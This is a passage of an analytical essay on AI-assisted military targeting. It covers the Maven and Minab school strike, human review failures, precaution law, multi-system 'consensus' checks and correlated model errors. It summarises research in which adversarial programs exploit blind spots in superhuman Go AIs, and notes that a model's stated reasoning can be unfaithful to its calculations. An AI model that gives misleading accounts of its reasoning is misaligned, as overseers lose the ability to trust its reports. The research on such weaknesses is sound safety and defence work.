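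Maven can suggest targets, rank them and help match them with weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

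Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works alongside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti's account suggests that Claude mainly summarised documents about sites already on a list. If so, it had less influence over which sites were on the list.

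An AI system can detect something correctly and still contribute to a wrongful strike. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

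### From a database entry to an approved target

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance. It was probably on a list that the US compiled over decades and that Central Command, the headquarters for Middle East operations, maintains. The table reconstructs the usual steps from Albergotti's interviews and later reports on the inquiry.

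| Step | What the reviewer sees | What happened with the Minab target |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst describes the site in an intelligence database | Satellite images and reports available at the time | The database listed the compound as military, and a later analyst's correction went into a separate system |
| Central Command prepares the target and its coordinates | The database entry and supporting intelligence | Officers used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency |
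| Military lawyers examine the target | The site as the file describes it | The file described a military site, which would normally be a lawful target |
| Specialists assess the risk to civilians | The file, plus whatever they find about nearby civilians | No such specialist reviewed the site |
| Reviewers confirm the target in the last 24 to 48 hours | The file, plus newer images if they look for them | It is unclear whether anyone requested a computer comparison of old and new images |
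| A commander approves the strike | The proposed target and the plan for hitting it | The school remained on the list |

Unless someone looks for new evidence, everyone after the first analyst reviews only a description of the site. The file on a school wrongly listed as a base looks just like the file on a real base. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

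Extra approvals add little protection if they all rest on the same entry. Suppose five people review each of 1,000 entries, 10 of which are out of date. If each reviewer consults fresh evidence and independently has a 50% chance of noticing an error, about 0.3 wrong targets will remain on average (10 × 0.5⁵), but if all five read only the original entry, all 10 will remain.

People could have followed all the reasoning involved in this case. Anyone could understand the claim that the building was military, and a recent photograph would have cast serious doubt on it. The photograph would have been just as useful if an opaque AI model had made the claim.

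Targets that emerge during fighting are harder to review. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional case based on technology that it says militaries already use. A phone enters a monitored area and sends a text in a dialect the analyst cannot read. No translator is available, so the analyst relies on a machine translation containing the words "launching soon". Another system scores the phone's registered owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough to classify him as a member.

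The analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence. It includes social media posts, phone calls and journeys near a military base, each selected or interpreted by other software. The analyst skips some of it and confirms the classification. An analyst who has three minutes and does not know the language cannot test most of the evidence, even though displaying it makes the score look open to challenge.

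### Why human approval did not find the error

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation. Erfan uses the newsletter to campaign openly against the Trump administration, and the headline is stronger than the article supports. The officials Bloomberg interviewed described reliance on AI as only one of several failures that combined.

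The first failure was outdated intelligence. According to Bloomberg, an analyst noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that investigators found the central failures were a missed note and unconnected systems.

The second was a lack of staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that removed about 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-protection personnel, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the military later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

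A rough calculation suggests what those cuts could mean. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. If looking at a recent satellite image and searching the internet took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. That is about 21 eight-hour days for one person, but only about two days for a team of ten. A proper check might take much longer, but a small team could still start with the oldest entries.

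The third failure was overreliance on AI under time pressure. Trump ordered an extensive assault in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to prepare and vet target lists in minutes, which had previously taken hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

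If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that its maker did not consider part of its function. This is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. The staff could have avoided it by finding out which faults Maven tested for, without understanding its algorithms.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. CNN's account is compatible with Bloomberg's report if the alerts came from software other than Maven, or if they flagged only the age of the intelligence, not the newer evidence that contradicted it.

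Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed people and not AI. According to every account published since, the error did begin with human analysts. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search far more information than a person can. But software can do this only if someone has connected it to the right information and set it to look for changes. Later reports suggest that people checked less because software had made the work faster, which makes it harder to choose between blaming people and blaming AI.

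### Whether Maven makes strikes safer

One terrible error does not show that AI-assisted targeting is worse than what it replaced. Albergotti compares it with self-driving cars, which also have horrific accidents but, he argues, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He also recognises that automation allows more strikes, which could outweigh an improvement in accuracy. An army that errs on 1% of 1,000 targets strikes 10 wrongly. If software halves the error rate but allows 4,000 strikes, the army strikes 20 targets wrongly.

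Maven arrived in Somalia early in its history, in December 2017 according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. In an Airwars study of Somalia published in November 2026, Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

The second finding is easier to defend than the suggestion that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so outsiders can compare periods but cannot separate the strikes that used AI from those that did not. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, months before Maven arrived, and the US was carrying out more strikes there. Total harm could therefore have risen even if each strike had become slightly safer.

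A better test would compare civilian deaths per strike, with and without Maven, in similar operations. Only the US military could make this comparison, and it may not have the necessary records. In February 2024, American strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets, Airwars reports. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty. When journalists asked whether AI had assisted the strike that killed al-Rawi, Central Command said it had "no way of knowing", according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

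That answer is a more basic obstacle to accountability than an opaque algorithm. A bank that could not say whether its fraud model had blocked a payment would be unable to answer an examiner's first question. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military cannot calculate the system's error rate in use or learn from its mistakes.

### The commander's duty to take precautions

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law does not require commanders always to be right. When in doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

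The US has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to say that commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

Courts judge a commander on the circumstances at the time, not with hindsight. The best-known example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the devastation of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. Although they did not, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

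This rule protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse them for failing to check the information they had. A commander who approved the Minab strike could argue that the file described a military site. A court would then ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that file, given its age, the time available and how easily someone could have checked it.

Time pressure is a weaker excuse for a deliberate target than for one that appears during a battle. The US and Israel chose when to begin the war, and the building could not move. A commander might want to keep the advantage of surprise and protect American forces by hitting many targets at once. These are serious reasons to strike missile launchers quickly, because the enemy can hide them, but they are less persuasive for a fixed building whose file was years old.

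These rules require a commander to have good reasons for relying on software's output, but not to understand how the software produces it. Having good reasons to rely on a target list includes knowing how old the data is and which errors the system does not check for.

When a commander cannot trace an output to its evidence, the most useful precaution is to check the conclusion independently. A current image can help show whether a building is a school, even if the commander does not know why the software or the database labeled it a base. However, images can mislead, and a building's use can change. If no adequate check is possible and real doubt remains about whether the building is a school, the presumption of civilian use means that the commander should not attack.

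Amnesty International (2026) concluded in March that the US had violated the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, told the UN that failing to take precautions is itself prohibited, and called for the strike to be investigated as a potential war crime.

The UN fact-finding mission went further in its September report, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime and had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

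Whether anyone committed a war crime depends heavily on what particular people knew. A state can break the duty of precaution by failing to verify a target, but an individual's guilt generally requires intent or, in the view of some courts, recklessness. The alerts that CNN described would support a finding of recklessness if the officials who ignored them understood that some of the old entries might now be civilian buildings. A routine alert attached to hundreds of files, most of them still accurate, would be weaker evidence of recklessness about this school.

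### US policy on human judgement

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

The Minab strike shows that this requirement can achieve little by itself. The directive covers weapon systems, whereas Maven is software for finding targets and planning attacks. When people choose the coordinates for a Tomahawk, they have ample opportunity for judgement. People had that opportunity at Minab but used outdated information. A rule against approving a fixed target without an image from the past month would have been more likely to save the school, because it specifies what the reviewer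 must examine.

Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, had told Albergotti in March of a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up with them.

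The Pentagon has few people working on the problem. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An official report described by The Intercept (2026) found that the military had cut staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while expanding its use of AI for both targeting and reducing civilian harm. Software could help a small team find old entries or nearby schools, but someone with the authority to stop a strike still has to investigate what it finds.

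### Who has answered for the strike

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon to account for the strike. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats sent a letter on 12 March asking whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. At a hearing on 19 May, Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the attack "correlated with a US strike" but would not confirm that the US was responsible. He also said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base, although a wall had separated the two for years.

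Cooper said at the same hearing that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. An official said the process had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. By 8 October, the US had still not conceded any civilian deaths, according to Airwars.

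None of these reports identifies anyone the Pentagon has disciplined. The military has responded more openly before. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months, the military published a redacted version of its inquiry and announced that it had disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges. Investigators of the Minab strike may have a longer history to reconstruct, but the reported causes are easy to explain in public.

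Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people missed, according to Bloomberg. Erfan treats this as correcting the gap that contributed to the strike. It may do so, but adding the feature is not an admission of fault, since a company can add a safeguard after an accident it did not cause. The feature also could not find a note like the 2019 analyst's unless somebody had connected Maven to the system that held it.

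Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires people to learn from the strike and reform their practices to prevent another. An unpublished inquiry can help the military do this, but outsiders cannot judge whether the reforms address the causes, or whether responsibility lay mainly with the person who approved the target, the analysts who kept the database, or the leaders who cut the staff and set the pace.

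A criminal trial outside the US is unlikely. Neither the US nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court could gain jurisdiction if Iran accepted it for this case, but the US would be unlikely to hand over a suspect. The UN Security Council can also refer a case to the court, but the US could veto the referral.

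## A proposal that commanders act on plans they cannot follow

The officers who approved the Minab target could have understood every claim in its file. A future commander may face a harder problem if an AI system recommends a plan that looks like a blunder and nobody on the staff can work out why the system chose it. In their 2025 article *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair argue that the commander will sometimes have to carry out such a plan anyway. Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an army officer at US Army Cyber Command. They would base the commander's trust on agreement among several separately built AI systems instead of an explanation.

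### Why Hill and Blair give up on explanation

Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to become much better than people at strategy in at least some complex fields. It can search more data for patterns than any staff could, and it can practise against itself without picking up human habits. Much of their evidence comes from games. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within hours. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, mastered the video game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found bizarre.

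They also argue that the more original a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. Officers learn to reason from familiar principles, past battles and clear chains of cause and effect, but a system trained only to win is not limited to plans that fit these patterns. If so, commanders will be most tempted to reject the most helpful recommendations.

Hill and Blair do not think an explanation would solve this problem, because the system could produce a comforting story unrelated to its calculations, and nobody would have time to check it in battle. They also do not want to rely on teaching officers to be more sceptical, because sceptical officers take longer to decide.

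The proposal's main historical example is from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. One of his generals, William Tecumseh Sherman, expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

The story shows that an expert's alarm does not prove a plan is bad. It works less well as a parallel with opaque AI, because Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it too dangerous. He also knew Grant and could argue with him. And a famous success is a poor guide to how often baffling plans work, because people are less likely to cite the failures as inspiring examples.

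### Checks borrowed from the artillery

Artillery crews often fire at targets they cannot see. An observer reports the target's position, and soldiers calculate the gun's direction and angle. According to Hill and Blair, a mission goes ahead only when independent calculations match within a set tolerance. They want a similar check for AI, which they call "calibration by consensus". Several systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would gain trust if the systems agreed on it.

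"Calibration by disagreement" comes from the way gunners correct their aim. They expect the first shell to miss. An observer reports where each shell landed and the crew adjusts the gun until they are accurate enough to begin the main bombardment. Hill and Blair would treat a conflict between AI systems as similarly useful information. A person would investigate the conflict, which might reveal bad data, a hidden bias or erratic behaviour. Without such checks, they say, human overseers will either approve everything or slow the machines to human speed.

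Checking that two calculations match protects gunners from arithmetic errors, but not from errors in the observer's report. If the observer reports a position one kilometre from the real target, the two calculations will still match and the shell will land a kilometre away. Several AI systems given the outdated database entry on the Minab school could likewise all have classified it as a military building.

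Correcting the aim works because the observer can see the target and where the shell landed. When AI systems disagree, the commander learns how far apart their recommendations are, but not how far any of them is from a good plan. An army also cannot repeat a campaign and adjust it after each attempt.

Whether two plans match is also much harder to judge than whether two firing solutions do. Two plans might both involve attacking from the north but differ in their timing, their reserves and what to do if the enemy destroys a bridge. Hill and Blair do not define how similar plans must be to count as agreeing. A loose standard could hide an important difference, but almost every plan would go to a person if the standard were strict.

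### How much agreement among three systems is worth

Suppose three AI systems each choose between two options, such as attacking now or waiting, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right in 0.9³, or 72.9%, of cases and all three are wrong in 0.1³, or 0.1%. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong 0.1 / 73.0, or about 0.14%, of the time. By acting only on unanimous answers, the commander reduces the error rate from one in 10 to about one in 700 without following any system's reasoning.

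Now suppose that half of each system's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false report or a convincing decoy, that misleads all three. This happens in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each system errs independently with probability q. Each system's total error rate is still 10%, so

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

and q is about 5.3%. All three systems are right in 0.95 × (1 − q)³, or 80.8%, of cases. All three are wrong in 0.05 + 0.95q³, or 5.0%. A unanimous answer is now wrong about 5.8% of the time. The table gives the results for 1,000 decisions.

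| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 729 | 808 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Sent to a person | 270 | 142 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The systems with shared errors agree more often, so they would look more trustworthy to a commander who saw only their answers. Disagreement exposes 99% of any one system's mistakes when errors are independent, but only half when the systems share a cause of error.

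Adding more systems can make a unanimous answer less reliable. With ten systems, at least one would often err by chance when the rest were right, but the shared cause would still mislead all ten together. A unanimous answer would then be wrong about 8.3% of the time, only slightly less often than a single system's answer. Acting on the majority answer would avoid this problem, but the error rate could never fall below the 5% due to the shared cause.

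An enemy also has a reason to increase that 5%. If the enemy learns that an army acts when its systems agree, the best deception is one that fools all the systems at once.

### How often language models err together

Several groups have measured how often different language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

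More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for Hill and Blair, since an army would want the most accurate systems on its panel.

These percentages cannot be used directly in the calculation for three systems. They measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong, and a choice between two options has only one wrong answer. Li and Hai (2026) studied such two-way choices in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models. They estimated how the models' errors were correlated on half of the questions and used this to predict how well committees would do on the other half. Their predictions scored 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.840 for predictions that assumed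 independent errors. They also proved, for a simplified committee, that adding voters cannot lower the error rate below a minimum set by shared errors.

Estimates of a quantity, such as the size of an enemy force, allow another way to express the overlap. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

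*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.4. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, but Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It is therefore unclear how much an army would gain by buying from several suppliers.

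A panel can also outvote a member that has the right answer. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

This is a serious problem for a proposal meant to help commanders use original plans, because most systems are likely to miss a brilliant plan. If one system finds it and the other two recommend something ordinary, the decision goes to a person, who by assumption cannot see why the unusual plan is better. A panel of programs slightly weaker than AlphaGo might well have outvoted move 37.

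None of these tests involved military planning, and an army could try to make its systems differ from one another more than commercial language models do, for example by combining a language model with a physical simulation and giving each a separate source of intelligence. Human advisers also share errors, especially if they attended the same staff college and read the same briefing, so the useful comparison is between a panel of machines and the staff who would otherwise advise the commander.

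Whatever systems the army chose, it would have to measure how often they were wrong together. To show with 95% confidence that their unanimous answers are wrong no more than 0.14% of the time, it would have to check about 2,200 such answers and find no errors. This is feasible for identifying vehicles in photographs, where people can later establish the right answer, but not for planning campaigns, because no army has fought 2,200 comparable ones.

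### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Go supports Hill and Blair's claim that machines can find better strategies than people, but a program that plays better than people can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which later analysts used to assess move 37. Their program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

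The attacking program used this trick to beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at a setting where KataGo is stronger than any human. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacking program loses to human amateurs at ordinary Go.

KataGo's confidence estimates gave no useful warning that it was losing. In the games it lost, it put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A commander who asked such a system how sure it was would have received a confident answer for most of the game.

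A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player online. Other people used it to beat four separate Go programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. An army that asked several AI programs for advice might similarly find that they all had the same weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests attempts to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, which stopped the original attacker. But a retrained attacker won 56% of games against a strengthened version from May 2024, even when that version searched very deeply. The researchers then put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing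 power, beat this copy in 81% of games at a moderate depth of search.

Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program around a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks still worked. They suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent that exposes the fault. Hill and Blair count self-play among the sources of AI's strategic talent. If Tseng and colleagues are right, systems with different designs would still share errors unless they also learned in different ways.

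The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, which an enemy might not be able to do with a military system. Secrecy would make such a system harder to attack, but it might not be enough. The program that had trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without retraining.

These results are a reason to keep a person watching even a superhuman system, because an amateur can see that the ring is in danger. But move 37 also looked like a mistake to the people watching, and it was not one. An observer could not have used KataGo's stated confidence to tell the two cases apart.

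### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

If commanders could learn the ideas behind a novel strategy in advance, they might not have to choose between obeying it blindly and rejecting it. The best evidence that people can learn such ideas comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) found unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

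They looked for ideas by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Each position produces a list of numbers, z, inside the network. The researchers searched for a second list, v, that gave the preferred line a score at least as high at every step t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

From the lists that met this condition, they chose one with as few large entries as possible, so that it would capture a single idea. They called this list a concept.

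Many such lists are useless because they apply only to a single position or describe something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether positions illustrating a concept helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games seemed to contain the same ideas.

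Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players together went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves.

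The experiment weakens any claim that people can never understand original strategies. Hill and Blair say only that commanders will not understand them immediately, which is consistent with the result. But if people can learn such ideas from examples, an army could have its officers study a system's plans in peacetime, so that fewer plans would surprise them in war.

Even after the lesson, some of the world's best players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues also quote someone who, after seeing AlphaZero's solution to one of the puzzles, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

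### Judging a plan that an army uses only once

A campaign plan has no agreed answer to check it against, whereas a chess puzzle does because AlphaZero is far stronger than the person solving it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a meaningless pattern in the data. He thinks an accuracy record is a reasonable basis for trusting a system that identifies vehicles, because someone can check its answers, but is least helpful for plans and for predictions of what an enemy intends.

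Suppose one kind of plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and a commander does not know which kind a system produces. One victory raises the chance that it produces the better kind only from 50% to 60%. The commander would need to see eight more victories than defeats to be about 96% sure that the system produces the better kind, and a system that wins 60% of the time would take 40 campaigns, on average, to get that far ahead.

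The enemy would not stay the same for 40 campaigns. Simpson notes in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that an army can build up a record for its system in training, but not against its actual enemy. Once the war starts, each side changes its tactics and equipment in response to the other, so the record becomes less relevant as the war goes on. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), commercial AI may have succeeded because of stable institutions that war does not provide.

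Pfaff proposes that commanders judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings. They would ask repeatedly whether the team notices what matters, offers plausible explanations and revises its conclusions when events contradict them. This suits a long campaign of many small steps, because early steps produce evidence before the army commits everything, but it helps little with a single irreversible move. It also brings back the need for explanations, which Hill and Blair hoped to avoid.

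### How people react to a machine's advice

Hill and Blair cite a Carnegie Endowment study, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024), as evidence that leaders hesitate to act on AI recommendations and slow decisions by questioning the system. However, the study's participants were technology and regional experts, not leaders. They discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which they had a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

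The experts immediately asked how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with advice from the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not say how many people took part or describe a comparison group without the assistant, so the exercise cannot establish how much AI slows decisions. But it suggests that people who know the subject will want reasons before they trust a plan.

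The participants also saw a danger that people would trust AI systems too much. One compared having an AI system in the room to having Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, there. Junior analysts might not dare to contradict it. Three such systems that agreed would presumably be even harder to challenge, whether or not their errors were independent.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on AI more systematically in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew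 the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more without making them better at judging it. But the participants were members of the public, nobody's life was at risk, and each aircraft had a known identity. The experiment is weak evidence of how an experienced general would treat a plan that seemed reckless.

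People may also judge an enemy's machines more harshly than their own. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. An army that acts on a plan it cannot explain may therefore struggle to convince an opponent that a disastrous result was an accident.

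### Whether commanders need an explanation

In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), published on the Australian defence website The Forge, Nicholas Carroll argues that AI systems should explain their conclusions. Australian military doctrine expects leaders to be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, colleagues and the public. Carroll doubts that they can do so if they do not know why a system reached its conclusion. If a system classifies a vehicle as hostile, he wants it to show which facts contributed, such as the vehicle's movements and radio signals, so that the commander can compare them with what the staff already knows.

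Simpson thinks commanders have less freedom than patients to insist on an explanation. A patient may reject a computer's recommended treatment because nobody can explain it, and accept a worse chance of recovery. A commander who did the same would impose the extra risk on soldiers who have to follow orders. If the army knows that a system's plans work better and lead to fewer deaths, Simpson argues, the commander has a duty to follow them. The argument is sound if the army does know this, but this is very hard to know for plans it uses only once.

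Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations matter less to military users than many people assume. They help the engineers who design an AI system or investigate its faults, but a soldier mainly needs to predict when it will work. Wood compares these systems to animals that serve in combat. A handler who has trained with an animal long enough to anticipate what it will do can work with it without understanding its mind. Wood also worries that explanations could become a formality that leads soldiers to trust a system more than they should.

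This is persuasive for a system that does the same job many times, such as one that shoots down incoming missiles. It is much less persuasive for the plans Hill and Blair have in mind, which are valuable partly because they are unpredictable. A handler who had no idea what the dog would do next would not have the kind of trust Wood describes.

A commander may be able to test a plan without understanding how the system found it. Simpson imagines an AI system that recommends sending a tank into a town, where officers would normally send soldiers on foot because hidden infantry can easily destroy tanks. The system might have inferred that the town is probably empty and that speed is essential to stop the enemy fortifying positions beyond it. Simpson assumes that the commander cannot see this reasoning and can judge the plan only by the system's general record. But an army could require the system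 to list the facts its plan most depends on, and then send a drone to look for infantry in the town.

The list might be wrong or incomplete, as a language model's account of its own reasoning can be. The staff could test it by telling the system that the town is full of infantry and seeing whether it still recommends the tank. If it does, either the list is misleading or the plan has an obvious flaw. This test would not prove that the plan was the best available, but it would protect the tank's crew from one obvious mistake. Scouting the town would also help meet the legal duty to verify targets, which agreement among machines with the same old information would not.

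All of this takes time, and Hill and Blair's strongest argument is that commanders may not have any. That is true when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. But they want AI to shape decisions at the higher levels of command, such as where to send armies and what to attack first, and staffs often have days or weeks to prepare for these decisions. Grant's march on Vicksburg took weeks, and his staff would have had time to question a machine that proposed it.

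## Whether a person can fairly answer for a decision they could not follow

A commander who carries out an AI system's plan without knowing why the system chose it may lose a battle and then have to answer to an inquiry, whether or not that is fair. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in such a case, and the same dispute applies to a bank employee who approves an opaque model's output. Part of the dispute is about facts that researchers can test, such as whether people who review a machine's answers catch its mistakes.

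### Harms with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. The manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody would blame a technician on Earth for steering a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

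A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so no manual can describe exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses a valuable meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to deserve blame for what they do. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

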